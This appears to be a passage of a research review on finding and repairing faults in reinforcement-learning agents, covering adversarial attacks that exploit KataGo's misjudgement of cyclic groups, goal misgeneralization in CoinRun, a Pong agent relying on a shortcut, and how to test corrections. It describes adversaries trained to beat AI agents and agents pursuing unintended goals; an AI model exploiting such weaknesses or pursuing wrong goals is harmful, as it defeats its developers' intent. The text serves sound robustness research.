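This gives a developer somewhere to look, but it doesn't show what causes the fault. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, layer 26 comes after the first large differences, so its channels may only reflect an earlier error. A channel that changes across the whole board might, for example, carry the network's estimate of who is winning. Breaking the loop greatly alters that estimate, so the channel would change even if it had no role in judging loops.

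Activation patching, which Jenner and colleagues used on the chess network, could help to settle this. A researcher could copy the two channels from the position with a broken loop into the run on the complete loop and see whether KataGo then judged the group correctly. If it did, the researcher could repeat the test in earlier layers to find where the error begins. Testing Wu's hypothesis would also require finding the running totals and checking whether they grow as information travels round the loop.

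Wang and colleagues suggested the channels as a possible place for targeted interventions but reported no such experiment. In the 2023 discussion, the researcher Haoxing Du said she had studied Leela Zero's network but not this attack, and that a group working on a related problem about liberty counting "didn't get very far". She still thought that getting a rough idea of why the attack works would probably not be very hard.

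### Whether the transformer result clears convolution

Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause of the cyclic weakness. Their experiment does show that a network without convolution, in this case a transformer, can have the weakness. Someone who had earlier suspected convolution conceded the point in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, but added that the attack on the transformer looked distinctly different.

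That difference is probably not important. Tseng and colleagues also trained a convolutional network by the same method, and the adversary trained against the transformer beat the convolutional network too. They then built a cyclic position on an 11×11 board that was won for Black, but the transformer, using 512 visits, gave White a 79.9 per cent chance of winning. When they swapped one stone to break the loop, the estimate fell to 1.7 per cent, which was roughly right. The transformer was therefore responding to the loop much as KataGo does.

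The same error can have different causes in different networks. KataGo might count liberties repeatedly because its layers pass information between neighbours, while the transformer makes a similar mistake for another reason. A transformer could also learn to pass totals from patch to patch, though its design doesn't require this. Wu had said before the experiment that he didn't know whether a transformer would do better. The experiment showed that the fault isn't limited to convolutional networks, but it didn't establish how KataGo's network produces it.

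Convolution might still make the fault somewhat worse. The comparison network became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength than the transformer did. Tseng and colleagues also cite a network that combines convolution with a transformer. It was more robust than a similar convolutional network on a set of cyclic positions, but it was still vulnerable. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

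Both the transformer and the comparison network became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they trained and got stronger at ordinary Go. One would expect this if ordinary games reward a method of judging groups that fails on loops. It also suggests that more training of the same kind won't remove the fault.

### The missing comparison with a mechanistic correction

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Tseng and colleagues report trying to correct KataGo by editing its network. Tseng and colleagues tested three defences that change the training games or the architecture, so the failure of these defences doesn't show whether editing the network would work better.

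If all the cyclic attacks depend on one faulty computation, editing that computation could in principle correct the agent's judgement of every kind of loop. This might give an edit an advantage over retraining, which has to teach the agent about many kinds of loop. The attacks seem to share a cause, because the ninth-round adversary won 36 per cent of games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's December 2023 network, which it had never trained against.

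The edit would probably have to do more than remove the faulty part. If Wu is right, the network uses the same method to judge ordinary groups, where it works well, so deleting it could make KataGo much worse at ordinary Go. The network may also have no correct method for loops to fall back on. A developer would have to add a new ability to recognise when a total has gone all the way round a loop, rather than strengthen or weaken an existing ability.

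## Using an explanation to decide what to retrain

A developer can use an explanation of the agent to decide how to retrain it, instead of editing the network. This is worth the extra work only if the explanation helps the developer find something that would be harder to find by testing the agent's behaviour.

### An agent built from readable concepts

Explaining an ordinary network after training is difficult, so some researchers build agents that a person can read from the start. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, presents agents of this kind for Atari games. These agents, called SCoBots, choose each move in three stages:

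1. An object extractor turns the picture into a list of objects, with properties such as their type, size, current position and previous position.
2. A relation extractor applies functions that a person has chosen, such as the distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. An action selector picks a move using only the resulting numbers.

The action selector starts as a small neural network trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. Another algorithm then builds a decision tree that imitates the network and whose rules a person can follow for any move. In Skiing, for example, one agent steers right when the horizontal distance to the left flag is more than 15 pixels.

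The design is a bottleneck because nothing in the picture can affect the move unless it is on the list. If a developer deletes an object from the list, the agent can't use it. Hilton and colleagues couldn't guarantee this when they tried to blind their CoinRun agent to buzzsaws, because the network had other ways of detecting them.

The disadvantage is that someone has to choose suitable concepts. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that a maze game like Ms. Pac-Man needs concepts their agents don't have. The researchers also read the objects from the game's memory instead of recognising them in the picture, which avoids most detection errors. When they hid 5 per cent of the objects and shifted the rest by a few pixels, versions of the agents with a neural action selector learned about as well as before on every game except Kangaroo.

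### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The tree for the Pong agent showed that the agent chose its moves mainly from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This strategy works because the computer opponent follows the ball with a small delay. In a sample of positions from random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 0.996.

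To check this, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. The agent's score fell to the level of random play, as did those of ordinary convolutional agents. Importance maps for the ordinary agents had looked sensible, highlighting the ball and both paddles, and had not revealed the fault.

Hiding the opponent is a behavioural test that would have exposed the failure without the tree. Pong has only three moving objects, so a tester who hid each one in turn would have found the failure quickly. But the paper describes it as previously unknown, even though Pong is one of the most familiar games in the field. The tree gave the researchers a reason to try that test, and it did so using ordinary games in which the agent was winning.

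The tree also shows that this agent was using the opponent's position all along. Without the tree, the unfamiliar picture alone could explain why the agent fails when the opponent is invisible. The convolutional agents have no tree, so it is only a plausible inference that they also used the opponent's position.

Delfosse and colleagues call the fault goal misalignment, but an agent that can no longer return the ball has a capability failure under the definitions used for CoinRun.

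### Training again without the opponent

The correction was to delete the opponent from the list of objects and train the agent on what remained.

| Agent | Score in ordinary Pong | With the opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|
| SCoBot with all concepts | 17.2 | About the same as random play |
| SCoBot without the opponent | 17.5 | Can still play |
| Convolutional network | 16.4 | About the same as random play |
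| Random play | −20.7 | |

The scores in ordinary Pong hardly differ, so they can't be used to detect the fault or the correction. Passing the test with a hidden opponent is also limited evidence, because the corrected agent never receives the opponent's position and hiding the opponent doesn't change its input. The test confirms that the agent can play without this information, but it doesn't show how the agent would cope with other changes to the game.

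The correction also removes information the agent needs to aim away from the opponent. This doesn't matter much in Pong, since steep shots are hard to return wherever the opponent is. A developer could instead delete only the distance between the paddles, but a neural action selector could recompute it if both positions stayed on the list.

Delfosse and colleagues also gave the agent a small extra reward for keeping its paddle level with the ball, and observed that agents trained this way didn't rely on the opponent either. A developer who suspects the fault can make this correction without a readable network, but needs the ball's position during training. Another obvious correction would be to train an ordinary network on games in which the opponent is sometimes invisible. Comparing that network with the SCoBot would show whether the readable design helped with the repair as well as the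 diagnosis.

Across nine games, SCoBots trained with a person's guidance scored higher than the convolutional agents in seven and lower in two. The larger loss was in Boxing, where they scored 69.0 and the convolutional agents scored 90.3. SCoBots without guidance scored 97.1 in Boxing, so the loss probably came from deleting concepts the agent needed, not from the readable design. The convolutional agents were also a fairly weak baseline. They scored 790 in Kangaroo, whereas the same kind of network scored about 13,300 on an older version of the game that doesn't randomly repeat the agent's moves.

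A person can also use the concepts to write new rewards, which is riskier than deleting an object. In Skiing, the researchers wanted the agent to pass between pairs of flags, so they first rewarded it based on its distance from the flags. The agent learned to stop between two flags and stay there. After they added a reward for speed, the guided agent scored −6,530, compared with −23,004 without guidance.

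In all these cases, the people interpreting the agents had also designed them. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) points out that researchers rarely test with people whether concept bottlenecks are as interpretable as promised. Such a study could give one group of testers the decision tree and another an editable version of the game, then count the faults each group finds.

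### Finding the moments that decide an episode

Another group of methods looks for the time steps that matter most to the agent's final reward, so that a developer can retrain the agent from those points. These methods don't explain how the network computes its moves, and they don't need access to its weights or activations. This makes them closer to the behavioural route than a reader might expect of methods called "explanations".

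Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, record many episodes and train a separate model to predict the final reward of each one. The last stage of the model is a weighted sum:

$$y = \sum_{t} w_t f_t + \epsilon$$

Here $y$ is the final reward, $f_t$ is the model's summary of time step $t$, and $\epsilon$ is random error. A large weight $w_t$ marks an important step. In the basic version, the weights are the same for every episode, so Guo and colleagues also use the correlations between steps to find the important steps in a particular game. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the result as a set of important time steps. Because the weights reflect what predicts the reward, a step can have a large weight without causing the failure.

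*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests for causes more directly by making the agent move at random at some steps. In Pong, random moves do no harm while the ball is moving towards the opponent, but they can easily lose the point when the ball is about to reach the agent's paddle. StateMask trains a second network, the mask, to replace as many of the agent's moves as possible with random ones while keeping the agent's total reward about the same. The important steps are those where the mask leaves the agent in control.

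### Retraining from those moments

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, simplify the mask and use it to choose where retraining starts. The full procedure is:

1. Freeze the agent and train the mask. At each step the mask outputs $m = 0$ to keep the agent's move or $m = 1$ to replace it with a random one, and its reward is $R + \alpha m$, where $R$ is the game's reward and $\alpha$ is a small bonus. The importance of a step is the probability that the mask outputs 0.
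2. At the start of each round of retraining, choose at random between two starting points. With probability $p$, run the original agent for an episode, find its most important step and restore the game to that moment. Otherwise, start from the beginning as usual.
3. Let the agent play on from there and train it on $R + \lambda \lVert f(s') - \hat{f}(s') \rVert^2$. Here $s'$ is the new situation, $f$ is a fixed network with random weights, and $\hat{f}$ is a network that learns to predict the output of $f$. The prediction error is large in unfamiliar situations, so this term rewards exploration, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.
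4. Update the agent and $\hat{f}$, then return to step 2.

The bonus $\alpha$ works roughly as a threshold. Suppose it is 0.01 and a random move just before the ball arrives lowers the expected score by 0.3. A random move would then lose 0.3 to gain 0.01, so the mask leaves the agent in control. While the ball is travelling away, a random move doesn't lower the expected score, so the mask replaces the agent's move with a random one and receives the bonus.

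The researchers tested RICE on four simulated robots and four practical applications. They also ran the same procedure from randomly chosen moments to measure what the mask contributes. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Task | Before | More ordinary training | Important moments only, no exploration reward | RICE from random moments | RICE from important moments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
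| Hopper | 3,559 | 3,639 | 3,652 | 3,649 | 3,664 |
| Walker2d | 3,769 | 3,966 | 3,967 | 3,970 | 3,983 |
| Reacher | −5.79 | −3.04 | −3.45 | −3.11 | −2.66 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,024 | 2,133 | 2,085 | 2,132 | 2,139 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.36 | 14.93 | 14.53 | 15.09 | 16.56 |
| Network defence | −23.64 | −23.58 | −26.98 | −25.94 | −20.02 |
| Driving | 10.30 | 13.37 | 7.62 | 11.72 | 17.03 |
| Malware evasion (%) | 42.20 | 49.33 | 50.13 | 48.60 | 57.53 |

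RICE has the best average in every row, but the mask's contribution varies greatly between tasks. On the four robots, starting from random moments achieved 86 to 94 per cent of RICE's improvement. In Hopper, the 15-point difference between the two is smaller than the standard deviation of either result. On the four applications, starting from random moments achieved at most 42 per cent, and in network defence it made the agent worse. The researchers also report clear advantages on versions of the robot tasks with rarer rewards. Knowing which moments matter therefore seems to help most when ordinary training has stopped making progress.

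Starting every round from an important moment made the agent worse at network defence and driving, which the researchers attribute to overfitting. RICE worked best when a quarter or half of the rounds started from important moments. Mixing in ordinary starts serves much the same purpose as mixing ordinary levels into retraining on failures.

These results measure average reward, so they show that the agents improved but not that RICE removed a particular fault. The mask finds moments when the agent's choice is much better than a random one, which aren't necessarily moments when the agent makes a mistake. In Pong, for example, the last instant before the ball arrives is important even for an agent that never misses. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that restarting from such a moment teaches the agent little if it already makes the best move there.

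A wrong goal would cause a more serious problem. When the CoinRun agent runs underneath a misplaced coin, a random jump might do better than the agent's own move. Training would then not push the mask to leave the agent in control, and the mask would label the moment unimportant. The mathematical argument for RICE assumes that in every situation the agent's move is at least as good on average as a random one, and that the agent already visits the situations a perfect agent would visit. An agent that has learned to ignore coins could easily violate both assumptions.

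### The Minecraft agent that attacks villagers

Researchers have examined a much larger network, Video PreTraining (VPT), which has 250 million parameters and plays the building game Minecraft. It learned first from 70,000 hours of video of people playing, and then by reinforcement learning to make a diamond pickaxe. It normally begins by walking to a tree and punching it to collect wood.

Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability in Action*, found that VPT can mistake a villager in brown clothes for a tree trunk. Vision models often recognise objects by misleading cues, so the researchers looked for villagers standing under leaves. VPT sometimes attacked these villagers but stopped once they ran away. The researchers then used invisible blocks to hold a villager still under some leaves and logs. In about 30 per cent of episodes, VPT punched the villager to death, which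 takes around 20 punches.

The researchers found the fault by changing the game and watching the agent, though the paper presents this as a discovery made with interpretability techniques. They got the idea from general knowledge about vision models, not from anything they had located inside VPT.

They examined the network afterwards by recording a 300-frame episode in which VPT attacked the villager, setting each of 8,192 outputs of its attention heads to zero, one at a time, and measuring the change in VPT's probability of attacking. Zeroing a single output had a meaningful effect only when VPT was already uncertain, and made no difference when the probability was near 0 or 100 per cent. This test doesn't locate the confusion between villagers and trees, which may depend on several outputs together or on the convolutional layers that process the picture before the attention heads.

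Even so, the researchers had a practical reason to look inside the agent. One episode takes about 15 minutes of processor time, so rare behaviour takes a long time to study. They once saw the agent pick up the logs it needed for a crafting table, drop them and go looking for trees. They needed more than 500 further episodes, or about 125 hours of processor time, to see this again. Replaying recorded frames and comparing action probabilities takes much less processor time.

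The one correction Jucys and colleagues tried involved no retraining. When VPT faces a real tree, its probability of attacking is often above 99.99 per cent, so they blocked any attack with a probability below 99 per cent. In a preliminary experiment, VPT left the villager alone, chopped down a tree and made a wooden pickaxe, but then got stuck trying to dig through grass. The original agent gets as far as an iron pickaxe in about 80 per cent of episodes. The threshold used only the agent's output probabilities, so it didn't depend on the analysis of the attention heads. The behavioural experiment suggests a more direct correction: training VPT in worlds where villagers stand under trees and attacking them reduces its reward.

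## Testing whether a correction generalizes

A test that looked only at the villager would have approved the rule that stopped the Minecraft agent from attacking him, yet the agent then got stuck digging through grass. Other corrections work only on the levels their makers had in mind. An edited network and a retrained one carry the same risks, so a tester can use one procedure for both:

1. Repeat the original failure. Run the corrected agent several times on the levels where the old one failed, because it picks its moves partly at random.
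2. Test new instances of the same kind, on levels that nobody used to make the correction or to choose between versions of it.
3. Vary a factor that the correction did not use.
4. Search for failures again, this time against the corrected agent. In a game with an opponent, train a fresh adversary and state how much computing it used. In a single-player game, rerun the search over levels.
5. Test the old abilities on ordinary levels and compare the results with the uncorrected agent's.
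6. Repeat the correction on agents trained from other random starting points, known as seeds.

The first three steps may take only minutes, while the search in step 4 can take hundreds of GPU-days, so it helps to catch a bad correction early. Step 5 often takes little compute too, but it has to come after the search because the search may lead to more retraining.

### New levels of the same kind

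An agent can pass step 1 by memorising the levels it used to fail. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect of memorisation in CoinRun, a game designed for this purpose. Agents trained on 500 levels finished 99.2 per cent of them but only 80.3 per cent of new levels. With 16,000 training levels, the figures were 98.0 and 97.8 per cent. A developer who retrains an agent on a few hundred failures and tests it on the same levels could easily see a score like 99.2 per cent even though the agent still has the fault.

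*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) makes the same comparison in 16 games, called Procgen. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels before they played new levels as well as old ones. In another experiment, the levels always came in the same order, roughly as in an Atari game. The agents learned to play the first several levels of most games, but testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the levels in general.

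Procgen doesn't guarantee that every level is solvable, though its designers believe that more than 99 per cent are. A corrected agent that fails 0.5 per cent of levels may be failing only impossible ones. Running the old agent on the same levels helps to avoid blaming the correction for those failures.

Edits to a network need to be tested on new levels as much as retraining does. The researchers who strengthened the Sokoban network's weights found the best version by trial and error, so a layout they used to choose it is no longer a fair test of whether the edit generalizes.

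### What to count as a failure

A single success rate can hide what a correction did. Suppose that a tester runs three versions of a CoinRun agent on 100 levels with misplaced coins, with these invented results:

| Version | Gets the coin | Runs past it to the end | Dies or gets stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 38 | 2 |
| Correction A | 75 | 23 | 2 |
| Correction B | 75 | 3 | 22 |

Both corrections add 15 coins. A leaves most of the goal failures, while B removes nearly all of them but makes the agent much less competent. The developer would next need more varied levels for A, and would need to find out why the agent keeps dying under B.

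It isn't always obvious which kind of failure has occurred. Langosco and colleagues applied their formal definition to artificial paths through a 20×20 grid, which is small enough for the calculation. The calculated probability that a path came from a goal-directed agent was 0.9999 for a path to the goal's old position and 0.07 for a path that mostly wandered at random.

In larger games, a tester can score the agent on the suspected wrong goal as well as the right one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* does this with a proxy score not used in training. If an agent misses the cheese but reliably reaches the corner, and still does well on ordinary levels, it is still capable but is pursuing the wrong goal. In Keys and Chests, where the wrong goal is harder to define, the researchers counted the keys the agent carried. The levels that separate the two goals had at most three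 reachable chests, so an agent carrying more than three keys was probably giving too much priority to collecting them.

#### The invisible-coin baseline

An agent that ignores coins still runs into some of them. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often this happens by measuring the rate at which such an agent would touch an invisible coin. Even the agent that had always trained with the coin at the end of the level touched visible coins more often than this baseline, so the coin may have influenced it slightly.

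If $b$ is the share of coins an agent gets by accident and $s$ is the share it gets when coins are visible, the correction's success is easier to judge as a share of the possible improvement:

$$\frac{s-b}{1-b}$$

Armstrong and colleagues' random agent scored 55.50 per cent, their ordinary agent 59.13 per cent, and their best corrected agent 71.70 per cent. On a scale where the random agent's score is 0 and a perfect score is 100, the ordinary agent scores 8 per cent and the best corrected agent 36 per cent.

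A correction that only makes the agent jump more will also make it touch more coins, so the corrected agent should have its own baseline. The tester can measure this by running the corrected agent on the same levels with the coin made invisible. If it gets 90 per cent of the visible coins and 65 per cent of the invisible ones, seeing the coin accounts for 25 percentage points of its success rate.

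### Changing something the correction did not use

If a developer retrains an agent with coins in random places, testing it with coins in new random places only checks the kind of situation it was trained on. For step 3, the tester has to change something else, such as the coin's colour or the agent's starting position. In CoinRun, for example, the tester could start the agent in the middle of a level with the coin on the left and the wall on the right. A retrained agent that still runs right and picks up coins along the way would fail this test, even though it would pass one with randomly placed coins.

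*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) introduced HackAtari, which produces more than 220 variations of 33 Atari games by changing values in each game's memory as it runs. In one version of Pong, the opponent stops moving while the ball travels towards the agent. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, the cars stand still. In Space Invaders, the player's shields move sideways by one or three pixels.

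Most of the variations make the game easier, which is a good design because an agent that does worse on a harder game may simply find it harder. To check that these variations were easier, the researchers recruited people who weren't expert players, let each practise one game for 10 to 15 minutes, and then tested them on the original and one variation. People's scores rose on 13 of the 15 games. Most agents' scores fell sharply. IMPALA lost less than the other convolutional agents, but its performance still fell by more than half on 10 of the 15 games. SCoBots, which are agents built from readable concepts, had the smallest overall drop, at 20 per cent.

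Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents rely on shortcuts. That is likely in games like Pong, but a lower score could also mean that the network can't process an unfamiliar picture, so it would help to count types of failure here too. Blüml and colleagues tested existing agents and didn't try to correct them. They also warn that developers may start fitting agents to these variations as the collection becomes popular, so anyone using it to test a correction should keep some variations out of the retraining.

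#### Whether the old goal is still there

Retraining can teach an agent a new goal without removing the old one. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* tested this by training maze agents to reach one object, such as a red cross, and then training them further to reach another. After both stages, the researchers put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, running 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs. Agents still valued features of their first goal, even features the second goal didn't have.

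The paper models this by giving each feature a value and adding up the values of an object's features. In its simplest form, with all features learned equally fast and no interaction between them, training on a goal changes the values $w$ to

$$w' = w + \frac{T - \phi \cdot w}{\lVert \phi \rVert^2}\,\phi$$

Here $\phi$ has a 1 for each feature the goal object has and a 0 for the others, and $T$ is the value that training gives to the goal. Suppose $T = 4$ and all values start at 0. Training on a red cross makes red worth 2 and cross worth 2. A black cross is then already worth 2, so training on it adds only 1 to black and 1 to cross. The agent now values the black cross at $1 + 3 = 4$ and the red cross at $2 + 3 = 5$. It would go to the black cross in every maze where that was the only object, but if both were present, it would favour the red cross, its old goal.

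The full model also lets some features gain value faster than others and lets training on one feature affect another. When the researchers fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it predicted the preferences of agents with two stages fairly well. A developer might therefore use such a model to decide which leftover goals to test for. The details are less certain, because each agent had a single seed and a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well.

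A test of whether the agent still prefers the old goal needs both the old and new goals in the same level, at various distances from the agent. With 100 episodes, the measured preference has a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points, so the test can detect a strong preference for the old goal but not a weak one.

### What a run without failures shows

The earlier calculation of how many random levels a rare failure takes also works in reverse. If the fault never appears in $n$ random levels, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that its rate is below

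$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a corrected agent plays 10,000 levels without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 0.03 per cent, or one failure in about 3,300 levels. After 100 levels without a failure, the limit is about 3 per cent.

A run of levels without the fault is stronger evidence that a correction worked if the fault was common before. If the original agent ran past the coin in a third of the levels, 100 levels without a failure are convincing evidence of a large improvement. If it failed once in 100,000 levels, it would probably have passed 10,000 levels without any correction.

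The limit applies only to levels drawn at random from the same generator. Testing ten thousand levels in which the agent starts at the far left provides no limit on failures in levels where it starts in the middle. The limit also describes an average over levels, which may be enough for CoinRun, since nobody is choosing levels to defeat the agent. In Go, a player who knows a weakness can aim for it in every game, so even a mistake that occurs once in a million ordinary games can be serious.

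### Why a failed search gives no such limit

A newly trained adversary tests the worst case. If it wins, the correction is incomplete. If it loses, the tester can't calculate a limit like 0.03 per cent, because the adversary's chance of finding an existing weakness is unknown and depends on its training method, starting point and computing budget.

Let $v$ be the probability, before the search, that the agent has a serious weakness, and let $s$ be the chance that the search would find it. If the search finds nothing, the probability becomes

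$$\frac{v(1-s)}{v(1-s) + (1-v)}$$

With $v = 0.9$, a failed search lowers the probability of a weakness from 90 to 31 per cent if $s = 0.95$, but only to 75 per cent if $s = 2/3$.

The lower value of $s$ is plausible for Go. Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of attack and defence, and in three of them the adversary did relatively poorly against the defender it had trained to beat. Someone who had stopped after one of those rounds might have thought the defender was robust. But the ninth adversary beat all the defenders, including those three, even when the defenders searched a lot. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the three weaker adversaries had got stuck during training. Three out of nine is a very rough guide to the chance of failure, particularly since each adversary started from the previous one.

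The tester can get a rough idea of $s$ by running the same search on the original agent. If the adversary can't find the known fault within its budget, its failure against the corrected agent is little evidence that the correction generalizes. Starting several adversaries from different points also helps, as Tseng and colleagues did to find more varied attacks.

The reported result should then include how much effort went into trying to beat the agent. Tseng and colleagues define robustness partly by how much computing it takes to train an adversary that beats the agent. Their other two criteria are whether the agent makes losing blunders that a person would not and, more tentatively, whether it can efficiently overcome its weaknesses by searching more during play. A tester might report that three adversaries, each trained with 10 per cent of the computing used to train the agent, won at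 most 2 per cent of games when the agent used 4,096 visits. Another developer could repeat that test with a larger budget, which wouldn't be possible if the tester had said only that the agent was robust. There is also good reason not to accept such a claim by itself, because new adversaries beat each retrained KataGo network.

### Whether the agent kept its old abilities

In step 5, the tester is usually looking for a small rise in a failure rate that is already low. If an agent fails a share $p$ of $n$ levels, the 95 per cent margin of error is about

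$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The original CoinRun agent hit a buzzsaw in 0.37 per cent of 10,000 levels, with a margin of error of 0.12 percentage points. The margin for the difference between two such runs is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or roughly 0.17 points. A smaller difference could easily be chance, so an edit could raise this failure rate by almost half without producing a clear result. A rise would have to be about 0.28 points, from 0.37 to 0.65 per cent, for the tester to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

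The claim that blinding this agent to buzzsaws had no measurable side effects is based on a test of 10,000 levels. The original agent failed 36 levels for reasons other than buzzsaws, and the edited agent failed 29. The 95 per cent interval for the change runs from 23 fewer failures to 9 more, so the claim is accurate, but the edit could still have increased these other failures by up to a quarter. The edited agent also hit a buzzsaw in nearly 13 per cent of its levels. Hitting a buzzsaw ends the level, so the agent could not go on to hit an enemy there, which may have hidden some side effects.

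Smaller effects require far more levels. Each agent would have to play about 420,000 levels to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10 per cent rise in a rate of 0.37 per cent. That is practical in a fast game. If a level takes 200 steps and a processor core runs the game at 2,000 steps per second, running the game takes about 12 hours, plus the time to run the network. The slow Minecraft agent would need about 2,500 hours to play even 10,000 episodes.

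Running both agents on the same levels can make the test more sensitive. Suppose each agent fails 37 of 10,000 levels. If the tester treats the runs as unrelated, the margin of error for the difference is 17 levels. If both agents fail 30 of the same levels, only 14 levels have different results, and the margin falls to about 7. This comparison also shows which levels the agent used to pass and now fails, which the overall failure rate does not show. The gain in sensitivity is smaller when failures depend on unlucky random moves, as they often did in CoinRun, because the agents will fail different levels by chance.

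Any claim that a correction has no side effects, including one made by retraining, should state the smallest effect the test could have detected. Even a small drop in performance can matter, because a fall in success rate from 99.5 to 99.4 per cent means 20 per cent more failures.

### Repeating the correction with other seeds

Testing an agent on more levels measures its performance more precisely, but doesn't show whether the same correction would work on another agent. In Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues' experiment, agents that trained on 8,000 CoinRun levels finished an average of 97.3 per cent of new levels, with a standard deviation of 1.04 percentage points across five training runs. Even if each agent played only 2,000 test levels, the choice of test levels would account for a standard deviation of about 0.36 points. Most of the variation therefore came from differences between the training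 runs, which used different seeds and training levels.

Experiments in this field commonly use five seeds. If a correction works in all five, the formula for runs without failures still gives an upper limit of 45 per cent on the share of seeds where it would fail. Anyone recommending the method to others therefore needs more seeds, although thorough tests of a single agent are enough for a developer who only needs to correct that agent. Testing an edit on another seed also means finding the relevant channels again in the new network, which is much more work than rerunning a training program.

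### Evidence from inside the corrected agent

Blüml and colleagues argue that altering the game is the only way to show that an ordinary network relies on a shortcut, because importance maps don't explain why a part of the picture matters. Their criticism of the maps is fair, but intervening on the network's activations is also an experiment and could add to the evidence from behaviour.

For a CoinRun agent retrained with misplaced coins, a tester could make three checks:

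- Train a probe to read the coin's position from the activations, and test it on levels where the coin is away from the wall. It should do much better than the same kind of probe on the original agent.
- Erase the representation that the probe found. The agent should then get coins only about as often as when they are invisible, but still avoid enemies and buzzsaws.
- Remove the end wall from the picture while a coin is in view. The probabilities of the agent's moves should hardly change.

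The second check is necessary because a network can represent something without using it, as the Sokoban probes for the agent's next move showed. All three checks should examine the actor, the part of the network that chooses moves. Repeating Langosco and colleagues' test of the critic on a corrected agent would be easy but not enough, because the actor may have learned something different from the critic.

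Researchers have done parts of this, mostly on uncorrected agents. Trinh and colleagues found indirect evidence that a faulty CoinRun agent doesn't represent the coin near the end of its network. The natural next step is to check whether the same layer represents the coin after retraining, but none of the CoinRun or maze corrections described here included this kind of before-and-after check.

The nearest case is in Go, where Wang and colleagues found that training KataGo on cyclic positions changed two channels in much the same way as breaking the loop did. They didn't test whether the later network represented loops correctly. Tseng and colleagues go further and write that the best Go agents fail to represent cyclic shapes even after adversarial training. Their evidence is that the agents keep losing to variations of the attack. A direct test of the representation would be useful, because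 a network that recognises loops but misjudges their safety may need a different correction from one that doesn't recognise them.

The result of an internal check still depends on which levels the tester uses. A coin probe that works on 1,000 levels may fail when the coin has a new colour, and so may the agent. But if the probe fails first on some unusual background, that background is a good candidate for the next round of step 3.

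The corrected Pong agent is a simpler case because anyone can confirm from its list of objects, without running a game, that it no longer uses the opponent's position. However, it could still use another shortcut based on the remaining objects.

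## Choosing between the two routes: the arguments and the costs

Examining a network takes time that a developer could spend finding more failures or retraining. In *EIS II*, a post in the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence, Stephen Casper argues that both kinds of work should have to meet the same standard.

Casper begins with a real failure from 2015, when Google's image software labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas, and imagines two researchers working on it. Alice studies the network for a long time, identifies neurons and weights that seem to process faces, and supports her account with five kinds of evidence. When another researcher later edits the network as her account suggests, it starts labelling many gorillas as people. Bob knows nothing about neural networks, but he notices that the training data contains very few Black people. Adding more photographs of Black people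 and retraining the network mostly fixes the problem without side effects.

Since the two researchers are invented, the story isn't evidence of how often edits go wrong. One reader pointed out that Google's actual remedy, at least as of 2018, was to stop the software from labelling anything as a gorilla. This removed the software's ability to label real gorillas along with the fault.

In an interview with Filan (2023), Casper described interpretability as useful for finding bugs and guiding their repair. But he objects to giving a method extra credit for being difficult or interesting when inspecting the training data might be enough.

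### Arguments for relying on behaviour

Any claim about what a network computes eventually needs a behavioural test. Researchers who study the internals of networks generally accept this, and Taufeeque and colleagues included such a test in their definition of a represented plan. Since a developer will need a behavioural test anyway, they might as well start with one.

But someone has to choose which experiment to run, and looking inside the network can shorten the list. Suppose a developer has $N$ possible causes of a fault, exactly one of which is right. Testing them in random order takes $(N+1)/2$ tests on average. If an internal analysis cuts the list to $m$ causes and keeps the right one, the average saving is

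$$t\,\frac{N-m}{2}$$

where $t$ is the cost of one test. Cutting 50 causes to 5 saves 22.5 tests. In CoinRun, a test takes a few minutes, so the saving hardly pays for an afternoon of analysis. For the Minecraft agent, 100 episodes take about 25 hours of processor time, so the saving is over 560 hours. The saving also grows quickly if the fault appears only when two factors change together. Fifty factors make 1,225 pairs, and narrowing them to the 10 pairs among five factors saves about 600 tests.

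The formula assumes that the right cause is already on the list. An analysis that wrongly removes it wastes the developer's time, and one that adds a cause nobody had thought of could be much more useful than the formula suggests. The Pong agent's decision tree did roughly this when it drew attention to the opponent's paddle.

Another argument for relying on behaviour is that it has succeeded more often. Changing the training levels greatly reduced the coin fault, and retraining KataGo on hand-built positions defeated the attack it was designed to stop. Even in Pong, where readable rules exposed the fault, correcting it involved retraining. This record partly reflects what people have tried, since neither of the teams that attacked KataGo reports trying to repair it by editing. Still, a developer who needs a working agent next month has good reason to prefer the behavioural method.

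Choosing between the two routes would be easier if researchers compared them more often. In *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, Atticus Geiger says that people who steer a model by changing its activations are less eager to test strong alternatives. To make a language model angry, for instance, they could also fine-tune it on angry text or ask it to be angry. Fine-tuning can be expensive, but some versions train far fewer parameters. Geiger wants these comparisons so that researchers can learn when fine-tuning is the wrong choice.

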